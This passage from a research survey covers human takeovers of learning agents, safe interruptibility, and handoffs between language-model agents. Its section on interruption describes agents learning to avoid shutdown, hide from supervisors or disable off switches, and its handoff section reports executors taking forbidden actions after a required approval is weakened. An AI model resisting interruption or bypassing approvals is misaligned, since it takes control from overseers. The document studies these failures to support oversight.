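Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The term comes from replacing the expert with the agent one step at a time. Each replacement adds at most u, and only when the agent chooses differently from the expert, which happens with an average chance of ε, so T replacements add up to uεT. With u = 1, ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the term is 1 instead of 100.

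The two results use ε for different error rates. In the second, it is the error rate in the situations the agent itself gets into, where 1 percent may be much harder to reach. DAgger also needs an expert who can label any of those situations, and the number of training rounds it needs grows roughly with uT.

The value of u matters most. It stays small if the expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for plain copying. For example, examples of recovery can't help an agent that has just deleted the only copy of a database, although examples of caution might have helped earlier.

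### Learning from takeovers

Labelling is awkward for people because a driver who says how they would steer, while the program does the steering, can't feel the effect of their own choices. DAgger can also let the expert drive part of the time, using a weighted random choice at each step to decide whose action the car carries out, but to a person this feels like a delay in the controls. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) instead lets the expert decide who drives. When the expert judges that the agent has entered an unsafe situation, they take the wheel, steer back to safety and press a button to return control. Only the stretches under the expert's control enter the training data, as pairs of what the agent could observe and what the expert did. The agent then trains on these and all the earlier data.

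Kelly and colleagues compared three agents on a real car that had to weave between simulated obstacles. Over five obstacle layouts, the cloned agent collided once and left the road six times, the DAgger agent collided once and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger agent did neither. They warn that this is too little driving to establish a difference, though HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily in simulation.

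Takeovers can also teach an agent when to call for help. Kelly and colleagues trained an agent made up of several neural networks and used the disagreement among them as a measure of its doubt. They recorded the doubt at each takeover and set a threshold by averaging the last quarter of these values. In simulation, the trained agent had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started from situations above the threshold as from similar situations below it. They proposed using the threshold to switch to a more cautious controller but did not test this.

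The method has two limitations that matter for software agents. Kelly and colleagues say it doesn't suit tasks where the expert can't quickly recognise and react to danger. With software agents, an operator often can't see that a script is writing to the wrong table. The data also leave out the agent's own steps before the takeover, so the agent learns how to get out of a bad situation but not which of its actions led to it.

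Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward, can also use those steps. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trains robot arms this way. A person watches the robot practise and can override it at any step with a 3D mouse. The system keeps two stores of data, one that starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations and one that records everything during practice. The person's corrections go into both, while the robot's own steps go only into the second. Training draws equally from the two stores, which gives the corrections extra weight. An image classifier that recognises when the task is complete provides the reward.

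Luo and colleagues found that short, specific corrections work best. They advise against repeated long takeovers that finish the task, because these make the learning algorithm overestimate how well the robot is doing, especially early in training. This is probably because the algorithm credits the robot's earlier situations with a success that the person produced.

The robots succeeded in every test, on tasks such as inserting a memory card and fitting a car dashboard, mostly after one to two and a half hours of training. HG-DAgger had the same number of practice runs and a similar number of human takeovers, but its success rate averaged 54 percent on the ten individual tasks where Luo and colleagues used it. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from how each method learned from the human help.

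In another test, they removed the corrections and gave the robot 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 or so. The extra demonstrations did not make up for the missing corrections of the robot's own mistakes on two tasks. Success fell from 100 to 48 percent on the memory card and from 100 to 0 percent on the dashboard. It stayed at 100 percent on flipping an object in a pan, where they considered takeovers undesirable anyway.

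The trained robots could also handle some new problems. When someone forced the gripper open mid-task, the robot grasped the part again and carried on, but Luo and colleagues give only examples of this, not a success rate. All the success rates come from robots working alone. They show that corrections during training make a robot more capable, but not how the trained robot behaves when someone takes over and then hands the task back.

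### Training a helper to do the intervening

HIL-SERL takes a lot of a person's attention. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do most of the intervening. The model estimates how far the task has progressed and compares recent progress with an expected rate. It intervenes when progress stalls for a long time, but not after a brief setback, which is common when a robot touches an object. To intervene, it searches a memory of past interventions for a similar failure, finds a better situation that the robot reached later in that run, and steers the robot towards it.

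On two tasks, removing the memory lowered the robot's success rate from 95 to 85 percent, although the intervention trigger remained just as accurate. This agrees with the experiments on language-model agents, where well-timed interventions helped little unless they gave the agent something useful.

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes a system that chooses among three controllers. The first is the robot's own policy, which is still learning. The second steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration. The third, CodePolicy, is a program that plans movements from the estimated positions of objects. A scheduler learns which controller works best in which situation. It also regularly makes the robot work without help for a while to test what it can now do alone. Without these trials, a scheduler might keep choosing a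 reliable helper and never give the robot the practice it needs to work alone.

| Method | Success, June 2026 study | Steps under human control | Success, October 2026 study | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | – | – | 89.7% | 0.8% |

Human control was measured during training, and success rates in tests afterwards. In the June study, UniIntervene had 7 more successes than HIL-SERL in 100 attempts, a difference that could be due to chance. This lead disappeared in the October study, which shared three of its five tasks with the June study. The reduction in human control appeared in both studies, but that measure depends partly on the operator. On the whiteboard-wiping task, HIL-SERL's operator controlled 30.5 percent of the steps in the June study and 63.1 percent in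 the October study.

UniIntervene++ needed almost no human control, but the robot still had help for 56 percent of its training steps, nearly all from the automated controllers. Success fell to zero on both tasks where Lin and colleagues removed CodePolicy. Part of the human work had therefore moved to the engineers who built the program beforehand.

A correction can return a robot to the right position without getting its task back on track. In one example, a robot had to pick up a ring and carry it to a new place, but closed its gripper on nothing. AutoSERL, another automated system, moved the arm back to the demonstrated path without reopening the gripper, and the arm completed the transfer motion without the ring. UniIntervene++ opened the gripper, realigned it and picked up the ring before continuing.

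Work on learning from takeovers continues. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares a new method with HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL, and *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists other recent systems, including one that learns to recover during long tasks directly from human corrections.

### Why an agent may learn to avoid interruption

An agent that keeps learning while people interrupt it may also learn from the interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, someone shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns at most 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay in and sort. The operator interrupts the robot to keep it dry, but the interruptions also teach it to neglect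 carrying boxes in, which is the more important job.

An agent may also learn to seek interruption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments, explains this with an agent whose return is zero once it is off. The agent does better by preventing the shutdown if it expects positive reward from carrying on, and by turning itself off if it expects negative reward. It is indifferent only if it expects exactly zero.

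Whether this happens depends on how the agent learns. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target. In this target, r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

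Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually comes next

Suppose the operator overrides the agent in situation s′ and forces a poor action. Sarsa uses the value of that forced action to update its estimate for the previous step, so it begins to assign lower values to situations that lead to interruptions. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in s′, whatever the operator made the agent do, so the override doesn't lower its estimate.

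In an example from Orseau and Armstrong, the discount factor γ is 0.5, and an agent can earn 0.9 per step in a safe place where nobody interrupts it, or 1 per step on a route where the operator may force a move that earns nothing. Without interruptions, the route is worth 2 and the safe place 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, the route is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay in the safe place and avoid interruption. Q-learning still learns to take the route, as it would if nobody interrupted.

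Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property, and that Sarsa gains it if the update replaces the forced action with the one the agent would have chosen. The proofs assume a finite world in which the agent can reach any situation from any other and try every action infinitely often. Interruptions must therefore sometimes fail during learning, although their chance of taking effect can rise towards certainty. The operator must also interrupt by overriding the agent's action, not by changing its reward or surroundings.

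*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that an agent's response to overrides depends on the quantity its training algorithm optimises. Methods that simply search for whichever behavior earns the most reward take overrides fully into account, so they can favor agents that hide from a supervisor, disable an off switch or avoid setting off a safety filter. Researchers first explained why some algorithms ignore overrides and others don't by whether the algorithm learns the value of the behavior it is following (on-policy, like Sarsa) or of some other behavior (off-policy, like Q-learning). That distinction doesn't predict the result, because one natural version of Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores overrides in the long run.

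Langlois and Everitt point out that an agent that ignores interruptions also won't learn to avoid damaging itself, because it plans as though its chosen actions always take effect. The warehouse robot would keep going out in the rain, and someone would have to fetch it each time. Safe interruptibility means the agent doesn't learn to resist or seek interruption, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will resume its work well.

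Takeover training is meant to make an agent learn from the person who intervenes. The agent can learn that the person's action was better without learning that supervision reduces its reward. HIL-SERL comes close to this. It stores the person's actions as experience, but values each new situation by what the robot's own policy would do there, as in the version of Sarsa that ignores overrides.

These results don't settle how language-model agents behave. Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a model's behavior directly towards higher reward. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists both policy gradients and Sarsa as unsafe without modification. But a model can learn to avoid interruptions in this way only if interruptions occur during its training and affect its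 reward.

### Training a language model to predict when users step in

An agent that can tell when its user is about to step in could stop and ask first. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, trained language models for this. They first collected CowCorpus, a record of 400 web sessions in which 20 people worked with a browser agent. Each person did ten tasks that the researchers had set, such as finding a flight within a budget, and ten of their own. The paper counts 2,748 actions by the agent and 1,476 by people, over 4,200 in all. (Its averages per session imply only about 500 human actions, so the two figures may count different things.)

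Participants intervened to correct mistakes, add preferences they had left out, and get past pages the agent couldn't operate. Guo and colleagues sorted them into four groups by how often, how much and when they intervened, and whether they gave control back. Takeover users intervened rarely and late, then tended to finish the task themselves. Hands-on users intervened often and alternated with the agent. Hands-off users hardly intervened. Collaborative users intervened selectively and earlier, and consistently handed the task back. Twenty people are a small sample for defining general types, but the groups show that a takeover may end the agent's work with some users and only briefly interrupt it with others.

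The researchers then trained two models on 1,247 steps from these sessions. Before each action the agent proposed, the model had to choose whether to ask the user or continue. The share of test steps on which its choice matched what the user did rose from 23.9 to 85.3 percent for Gemma 27B and from 18.3 to 81.7 percent for LLaVA 8B. The reported gains of 61.4 and 63.4 percent are percentage points.

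The gains are less impressive than they look because users intervened at only about 15 percent of the test steps, so a model that never asks would be right 85.3 percent of the time. Before training, Gemma predicted far too many interventions, and it mainly learned to predict fewer. Its F1 score on the interventions themselves rose only from 0.264 to 0.302, compared with 0.257 for a model that asks at every step. A separate timing score rose from 0.187 to 0.303, slightly above the 0.293 of Claude 4 Sonnet, which had no such training.

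The models also learned to predict when users intervene, which may differ from when intervention helps. Some interventions in the recordings were probably unnecessary, such as when a user corrected a slip that the agent was about to fix, and a model that predicted interventions perfectly would ask the user for input at those moments too.

In a final study, Guo and colleagues added the trained model to the browser agent and left the rest of the agent unchanged. Sixteen people used it and answered six questions about effort, control, speed and how well the agent matched their preferences. Their ratings averaged 36.8 percent higher than earlier ratings of the agent without the model. Only 4 of the 16 had used the earlier version, and the study did not randomly assign people to the two versions. The earlier version asked for confirmation much more freely, so people may have preferred the new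 one just because it interrupted them less. The ratings also don't measure whether the agent completed more tasks or repaired more of its mistakes.

### How much of the difference comes from training

The best evidence that training matters comes from experiments that change the training but keep the robot and task the same. Success fell sharply on two of three tasks when Luo and colleagues removed the corrections, and similar amounts of human help achieved much less when they replaced reinforcement learning with copying. Mathematical analysis shows that changing one term in Sarsa's update determines whether the agent learns to avoid interruptions. CowCorpus shows that training can change how often a language model would ask for help, but not that asking leads to better results.

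Comparisons of finished language models are much weaker evidence. MiniMax-M2.1 and GLM-4.7 come from different companies and differ in architecture, original training data, and any later practice with tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed more of its own errors than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its developer may have changed many things between the two. Any of these differences could affect how a model responds to an interruption. The trained critics and monitors in earlier experiments don't help either, because they changed the timing of interruptions without changing the agent.

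Researchers could test this directly by training one copy of a language model on clean, successful runs and another copy on an equal amount of data that includes mistakes, interruptions and recoveries. They would then interrupt both copies at the same points in the same tasks and compare the recovery rate r and the disruption rate d. The second copy's data would need to include some interruptions of work that was going well. In HG-DAgger's data, every takeover follows something the expert judged unsafe. A language model trained only on such examples might learn that an interruption always means it was wrong, and abandon correct answers when interrupted.

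## Experiments on taking over unfinished work

Stopping an agent leaves its task unfinished, and someone has to continue from what it left behind. In the invented record migration, the second run had the instruction and a half-filled database but no list of the records already moved. Researchers have begun to measure how much this kind of missing information hinders whoever takes over. In their experiments, this successor is another language model instead of a person, so they can repeat a takeover thousands of times under the same conditions.

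In most of these experiments, a first agent, the predecessor, begins a task, and researchers stop it at a point set by a predetermined rule. They give identical copies of its files, as they stood at that point, to several successors, which differ only in the information they receive about the earlier work.

### The cost of finding out what happened

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) use the title phrase for the extra effort a successor spends because its predecessor left the work unexplained. They took 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems reported in open-source software, each with tests that show whether a fix works. The model Qwen3.6-27B began every task. They used up to three stopping points per task, 181 in total: after the first edit to the source code, after the first test result, and after the first edit that followed a failed test.

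Every successor received the original task and the frozen files. One group received nothing else, a second also got the predecessor's full trace, a third got a summary in free prose, and a fourth got a structured note with fixed fields. A program filled in what it could read from the logs, such as the changed files, the last test command and its result. A model filled in the rest, including how the predecessor understood the problem, what had failed, what was still uncertain, what might need undoing and what to do next. The experiment used three successor models and produced 2,172 takeovers.

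The table gives the share of tasks solved, followed by the median number of events in a takeover. An event is one action by the model or one result from a tool.

| Successor | Files only | Full trace | Free summary | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4%, 99 events | 52.5%, 41 | 51.4%, 53 | 50.8%, 55 |
| Gemma | 42.5%, 49 events | 49.2%, 21 | 44.2%, 33 | 43.6%, 39 |
| Devstral | 34.3%, 175 events | 49.2%, 73 | 43.6%, 123 | 44.8%, 125 |

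Any record of the earlier work cut the median number of events by 20 to 59 percent and the total text the successor had to process by 42 to 63 percent. The saving persisted when KC and Budathoki repeated some takeovers three times and when they had other models start the tasks.

The gains in tasks solved are smaller and less even. The trace helped all three successors by more than chance would explain, while the two kinds of note clearly helped only Devstral. If the record is treated as the intervention, these effects can be measured with the recovery rate r and disruption rate d. From files alone, Devstral solved 62 of the 181 tasks. With the trace, it solved 33 of the 119 it had failed and failed 6 of the 62 it had solved, so r is 0.28 and d is 0.10. With a structured note, Gemma gained 10 tasks and lost 8, which two runs under identical conditions could easily produce.

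Some of the benefit came from successors breaking fewer finished solutions. At 61 of the stopping points, the predecessor had already solved the task, so the successor only had to avoid breaking the solution. Devstral broke 14 of these 61 solutions when it had only the files, and 1 when it had the free summary. This difference of 13 accounts for most of the 17 tasks that the summary added to Devstral's total. At the 110 stopping points where the work was unfinished and nothing was broken, successors with only the files solved between 14 and 24 percent, and the best record raised this to between 24 and 28 percent. Gemma did slightly worse on these with either kind of note than with none. A good record therefore saves a lot of rediscovery, but it rarely enables a successor to solve a task it otherwise couldn't.

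### Why stops after a failed test cost the most

Successors that had only the files needed the most events when the previous agent was stopped after a failed test. Qwen's median was 122 events, compared with 101 after a first edit and 93 after a first test result. Gemma and Devstral showed the same pattern.

By that point the predecessor has run a test, seen it fail and changed the code. The files contain the changed code, but usually not the test command, the error message or the reason for the change. The successor can't tell whether the edit is a finished repair, a guess or a leftover from an abandoned idea, so it has to rerun the tests and work out the reasoning itself. With the full trace, Qwen solved 15 of these 31 tasks instead of 11, Devstral 12 instead of 6, and Gemma 14 instead of 12. With the free summary, Gemma solved only 10.

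These numbers are small and come from the 31 tasks on which the predecessor ran into trouble. Part of the extra cost may reflect harder tasks. The explanation still fits the data well, because failed attempts leave less evidence in the files than any other part of an agent's history.

### A long trace or a short note

The median successor that got the trace began with a prompt of 87,000 characters, compared with 10,000 for a structured note and 7,200 for no record. All the prompts contained the task and some instructions, so the note itself added about 2,800 characters, or roughly a page, and the trace added about 80,000. The longest prompt with a trace had 471,000 characters.

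Reading the long trace at the start often saves a model at least as much reading later. Qwen processed about 1.63 million tokens (short pieces of text) per takeover from files alone, 811,000 with the trace and 660,000 with the structured note. Gemma and Devstral processed no more text with the trace than with the notes, because the trace left them less to look up later. These totals exclude the tokens used to write the notes.

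A short note may omit a detail the successor needs. KC and Budathoki found notes that were broadly accurate but left out an exact test command or a warning. In one task, a structured note left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor failed, while successors with the trace or the free summary succeeded. In another, only the successor with the structured note succeeded. That note identified the bug, the relevant test and the predecessor's doubt about its own partial fix. Each of these results comes from a single run, so they illustrate how a record can help or mislead but can't be used to rank the formats. Successors with traces also spent effort separating old dead ends from useful evidence.

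Some successors also trusted the predecessor's interpretation too much and continued along an unproductive path, even though every prompt told them to treat the record as historical notes and check important claims against the files.

### Knowing what is done and acting on it

Fixing code tests many abilities at once, which makes it hard to tell whether a successor failed to learn the state of the work or failed to use it. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with HSC-Bench, a set of 1,039 tasks. In 300 of them, the successor has to find the code relevant to an unsolved problem. In the other 739, which are artificial, it continues a conversation, a customer order or a report on unfinished file work. A program checks its answer and actions in these tasks against 8 to 17 requirements.

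Six models each took over from the same histories, once with the most recent part of the transcript and once with structured state, an equally long but organised record of facts, decisions, finished actions and remaining work. Structured state helped all six models on the code tasks. GPT-5.4's score for finding the right lines, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.075 to 0.229. The main reason is that, where the predecessor had already come across the relevant files, structured state kept 93 percent of their locations, while the recent transcript kept only 13 percent.

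On the continuation tasks, structured state raised the average share of requirements met for five of the six models. The exception was Kimi K2, whose mean score fell from 82.8 to 79.5 out of 100. Its score rose 6 points on conversations but fell 9 on customer orders. Yet the share of tasks on which Kimi met every requirement rose from 27.5 to 36.5 percent. This can happen if the successor completes more tasks perfectly but meets fewer requirements on the others. The share of tasks completed in full is the more useful measure for an operator who needs every requirement met.

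That figure depends on the scoring rules, however. Structured state raised the share of perfect results for all six models under the main rules. When Li, Maeda and colleagues also required the order status to match in one further field, structured state lowered the share for five of the six models, although only one of those declines was clearly more than chance.

Successors also don't always act on a record of finished work. In one task, the predecessor had already updated a customer's address and only a final report remained. Qwen's structured state listed the update as completed, but Qwen made it again and never submitted the report. In 19 tasks, both the structured state and the recent transcript named the finished update and the address. On those tasks, successors given structured state repeated the update in 2 of 114 attempts, both on this one task, and successors given the transcript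 never did. Over all the tasks with tools, structured state raised the share of successors that correctly reported the completed actions from 77 to 87 percent, but the share that kept to a single update stayed at about 95 percent.

The repeat was harmless here, but a 2 percent failure rate would be too high for payments. A note that marks a payment as sent therefore cannot replace an idempotency key.

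The researchers also tested GPT-5.4 with a prose summary to compare it with structured state. Structured state scored 5.4 points higher, but the researchers had cut many of the summaries short to equalise length. The advantage was 3.0 points on the 429 tasks where the summary was intact and both formats drew on the same information. KC and Budathoki found almost no difference between the two formats. The results probably differ because of the tests used. In HSC-Bench, successors must report particular facts, which a list of fields supplies almost ready-made, whereas a software test checks only whether the code works.

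Every model did better on average with the full history than with structured state. But even with the full history, GPT-5.4 met every requirement in only 57.9 percent of tasks, compared with 85.3 percent when the researchers gave it the correct current state directly. Since the model had all the information in both cases, much of the difficulty lies in working out what is currently true from a long history.

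### How a firm limit turns into advice

A limit on what the agent may do is particularly easy to lose in a handoff, because the work done so far doesn't show it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, using artificial office tasks with three stages. A reviewer model finds a reason to stop, such as a missing approval, and a second model writes the handoff. A third model, the executor, sees the handoff but not the full policy and chooses an action.

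In one example, the reviewer finds that nobody has given the security approval needed to send a summary to a vendor. The handoff mentions the approval but describes it as a formality that shouldn't delay meeting the deadline. Every fact is still in the record, but the executor doesn't treat the approval as a requirement. It notes that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

The researchers ran 1,296 such cases with six model configurations and kept only those in which the reviewer had recognised the problem. The table shows how often each kind of handoff weakened or lost the limit and how often the executor then chose a forbidden action.

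| Kind of handoff | Limit weakened or lost | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the limit on unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Leaves the approval for someone later to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarises a summary several times | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Summarises but keeps fixed fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fits the limit into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeats that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
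| Cites a similar past case | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Repeated summaries damaged the limit most often, but leaving the approval to someone later led to forbidden actions about twice as often as repeated summaries did. An executor sometimes stays cautious when the limit is missing, but it can read a sentence that passes responsibility onward as permission.

The researchers designed the conditions to put pressure on the limit, and the executor's basic instructions let it proceed when the handoff contained only a caveat, so these percentages don't estimate how often ordinary handoffs fail. A smaller check with other models also found large differences between them. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning weakened the limit in 2.9 percent of cases and never chose a forbidden action, while one version of DeepSeek chose a forbidden action in half of its cases.

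Evidence from real work shows the same pattern, at lower rates. When an agent's working context fills up and the harness summarizes it, the agent is in effect handing off to itself. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 coding sessions between people and agents and found 269 instructions that users had given before such a summary. The next summary dropped 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, 36 percent of those about how to work, and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often rediscover what it is building by reading its files, but an instruction such as "don't touch the login code" may exist only in the conversation.

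Losses add up when each summary draws on the previous one. In a programming test with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average, the tenth about two and the thirtieth nearly all three, although the models were explicitly told to include constraints. Models differed here too. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), another test of the same problem, found that only about 17 percent of users' side constraints survived, according to Salle and colleagues, but it used mostly open-weight models and imitated summaries by cutting runs off at a set length.

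Shortening the record doesn't have to cause harm. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents broke no constraints when the shortened context included them, but did so in 87 percent of cases when it left them out.

Sun and colleagues tested how to repair a weakened limit by giving each of 64 damaged handoffs to two executors. Without repair, the executors recognised the limit 6 percent of the time and chose a forbidden action 85 percent of the time. The full repair added four fields: a label marking that the action must stop, the condition to meet first, the person or team that could approve it, and a safe alternative. With all four, recognition rose to 99 percent and forbidden actions fell to zero. Recognition fell to 41 percent without the stop label, but stayed above 90 percent when any one of the other three fields was left out.

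In a related test with newly written handoffs, adding only the stop label reduced forbidden actions from 81 percent to zero, while adding only the condition left them at 73 percent. Writing that security approval is missing apparently helps little without also writing that nobody may send the file until the approval arrives.

An instruction to check for authorisation before acting worked nearly as well. It cut forbidden actions from 85 to 1.6 percent, and stricter versions cut them to zero. But the instruction did not repair the handoff note, which still described the approval as a formality, and the next reader may not have the same instruction. Checking only whether the next action was safe would not detect this problem.

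### Who should write the record, and for whom

The model that did the work (the sender) can write the summary, or the model taking over (the receiver) can read the trace and write its own. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol, so that each pair had a cheaper, weaker model and a more expensive, stronger one from the same company. They switched models in both directions, at seven points in the work.

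The table shows how much of the success gap between the weaker and stronger models each combination recovered. Zero means the pair did no better than the weaker model alone, and 100 means it did as well as the stronger one. All receivers kept the edited files.

| Record passed on | Claude, weak to strong | GPT, weak to strong | Claude, strong to weak | GPT, strong to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
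| Summary by sender | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Summary by receiver | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| None (files only) | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

The Claude models solved 2 to 3 percentage points more of the tasks when the sender wrote the summary, whichever model was the sender. With the GPT models, it made no clear difference who wrote it, so Ganz and colleagues draw no general conclusion about authorship. When the weaker model was the sender, using its summary was cheaper because the expensive model didn't have to read the whole trace. A Claude run cost $0.75 on average with Haiku's summary and $0.98 when Opus wrote its own.

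The direction of the transfer mattered more. A strong model taking over from a weak one did best with the files alone and no record of the earlier work, while that condition was the worst for a weak model taking over from a strong one. The first result seems to contradict *Handoff Debt*, in which files alone were the worst option, but the models in that study were of similar size, and a much stronger receiver loses less by working things out again. The prompts in *Handoff Debt* also warned successors to check what they read, whereas the full-trace condition here didn't mention the change of model. Adding a sentence that mentioned it raised the share of the gap recovered with the Claude models from 48 to 55 percent, still below the 64 percent for files alone.

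Sometimes it was better to discard the earlier work as well. Opus solved 69 percent of tasks at $1.61 each when it continued from Haiku's full trace. Starting over with Opus would have solved 79 percent at $0.90 each, including the cost of Haiku's attempt. Starting over is an option for code in a sealed environment, but not after an agent has written 6,000 records to a live database.

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, offer an explanation for the reversal. They switched models between linked tasks, such as a series of purchases under one budget. A model that inherited another's history began to work like that model. A strong model given a weak model's shopping history mentioned the budget and checked its work less often, almost as rarely as the weak model did. A weak model given the strong model's history picked up better habits, such as writing more detailed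 searches.

Replacing the full history with a summary reduced this copying in both directions. When a small Qwen model handed over to a large one, the summary raised average success from 23.7 to 29.9 percent. When the large model handed over to the small one, it lowered average success from 28.6 to 14.7 percent. The reduced copying of habits may not account for all of these changes, since a summary also drops facts.

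A third way to pass on a long trace is to leave it in a file that the receiver can search. *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared such a log file with placing the whole history in the receiver's working context. When a weak model handed over to a strong one, the log file did better in 10 of 12 comparisons and tied in one. In one comparison, Kimi K3 took over late from a small Qwen model and solved 50 percent of tasks at $2.52 each with the log file, compared with 37 percent at $5.76 with the history in context. When a strong model handed over to a weak one, the full history in context was usually better if the strong model's reasoning was visible. It was usually worse when the strong model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which hides most of its reasoning and so gave the receiver less to learn from.

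Timing also affected whether a weaker model could finish a stronger one's work. Li, Jiang and colleagues examined tasks that the small model failed after an earlier handoff but completed after a later one. By the later point, the strong model had usually built something that ran, tested it and narrowed down the remaining work. The small model could succeed even if the test had failed. In one task, a file compressor still produced unreadable output, but the strong model had traced the fault to how the program encoded the first piece of data. The small model rewrote that part and passed.

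The strong models did not reliably hand over at the right moment. When the researchers described these signs and asked the models to hand over once they appeared, Kimi K3 never handed over in 113 tasks, GLM-5.3 did in 6, and GPT-5.6 Sol did in all 113 but saved relatively little money. A small separate model trained to recognise the signs did better, cutting costs by 66 percent on average. In 12 of 22 settings, its results improved or fell by less than 5 percent. Telling a model to ask for help at the right time may be just as unreliable when the helper is a person, though these experiments gave the models no reason to hand over except cost.

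### What may hold for human successors

A person taking over would face the same gaps in the record. Someone who opens a half-repaired program sees the changed lines, but not why the agent changed them, which test had failed or what the user had ruled out. A person might fill some gaps that the models couldn't, for example by asking the user or by knowing the company's rules on approvals. But they would first have to realise something was missing, and they would have no reason to ask about a limit that a summary had left out.

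The case for handing over the full trace is much weaker when the successor is a person. A typical trace added 80,000 characters, or some 13,000 words, much of it program output. Reading that would take close to an hour, while the structured note takes a couple of minutes. In the coding experiments, successors given the trace solved more tasks than those given notes, but they could take in the whole trace before their first action, which an operator dealing with a live fault can't do. A short note with a searchable log behind it seems more sensible for people, although nobody has compared these formats with people in the same controlled way.

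It is harder to predict how carefully a person would check the record. KC and Budathoki told every successor to verify it, and some still relied on it too much. An experienced engineer may be more suspicious than a model, but a tired one may accept a confidently worded note because rerunning the tests takes twenty minutes. The finding that strong models do better without a weak model's trace raises the worry that a capable person who reads the agent's wrong diagnosis first may adopt it. That finding doesn't apply directly to people, though, because a person taking over from an agent can have better judgement but be worse at reading code.

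These experiments also make it easier than usual to work out the current state of the task, because the researchers froze the files, and in the coding tasks the files held nearly everything that mattered. An operator who takes over a migration has to deal with a database that other people are using and requests that may still be in transit, so even an accurate note can be out of date by the time the operator has read it.

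## Studies of people who supervise agents and take over from them

Unlike a language model, which can use its full abilities from the first step, a person who takes over a task may be out of practice, may have been looking at something else, and may need several minutes to work out what is going on. Researchers studied these difficulties in factories, aircraft and cars decades before there were software agents to supervise, and many of them have appeared again in recent experiments with agents.

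### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983) described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation*, writing mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a plant because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they can't automate, including taking over when the automation fails. The operator therefore spends most of the time watching, then has to handle the most difficult moments with little practice.

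Operators lose skills they don't practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overcorrects and makes the process swing around the target. After a long period of only watching, a once experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from their own last correction. Operators also forget how the plant behaves. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had learned by running them manually, and that their successors would never have that experience.

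An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. This picture consists more of predictions and decisions about what to do next than of raw readings. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it. Someone who has to take over immediately can't do that, so their first decisions are based on very little information.

Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when the alarms fail. If a company installed a computer because it makes faster and better decisions than a person, the operator cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether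 they look acceptable.

Some of Bainbridge's remedies could apply to agents too. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. Where it isn't, as with an aircraft in flight, thoroughly rehearsed responses can give the operator time to think. Operators can keep their skills by controlling the process themselves for part of each shift or by practising on a simulator, although a simulator can't prepare them for faults nobody has foreseen. Automatic systems should also fail obviously. A controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until it is too large to control, and an agent that works around one error after another might do the same. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because normal work gives their operators so little practice at taking over.

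### What people lose when they only watch

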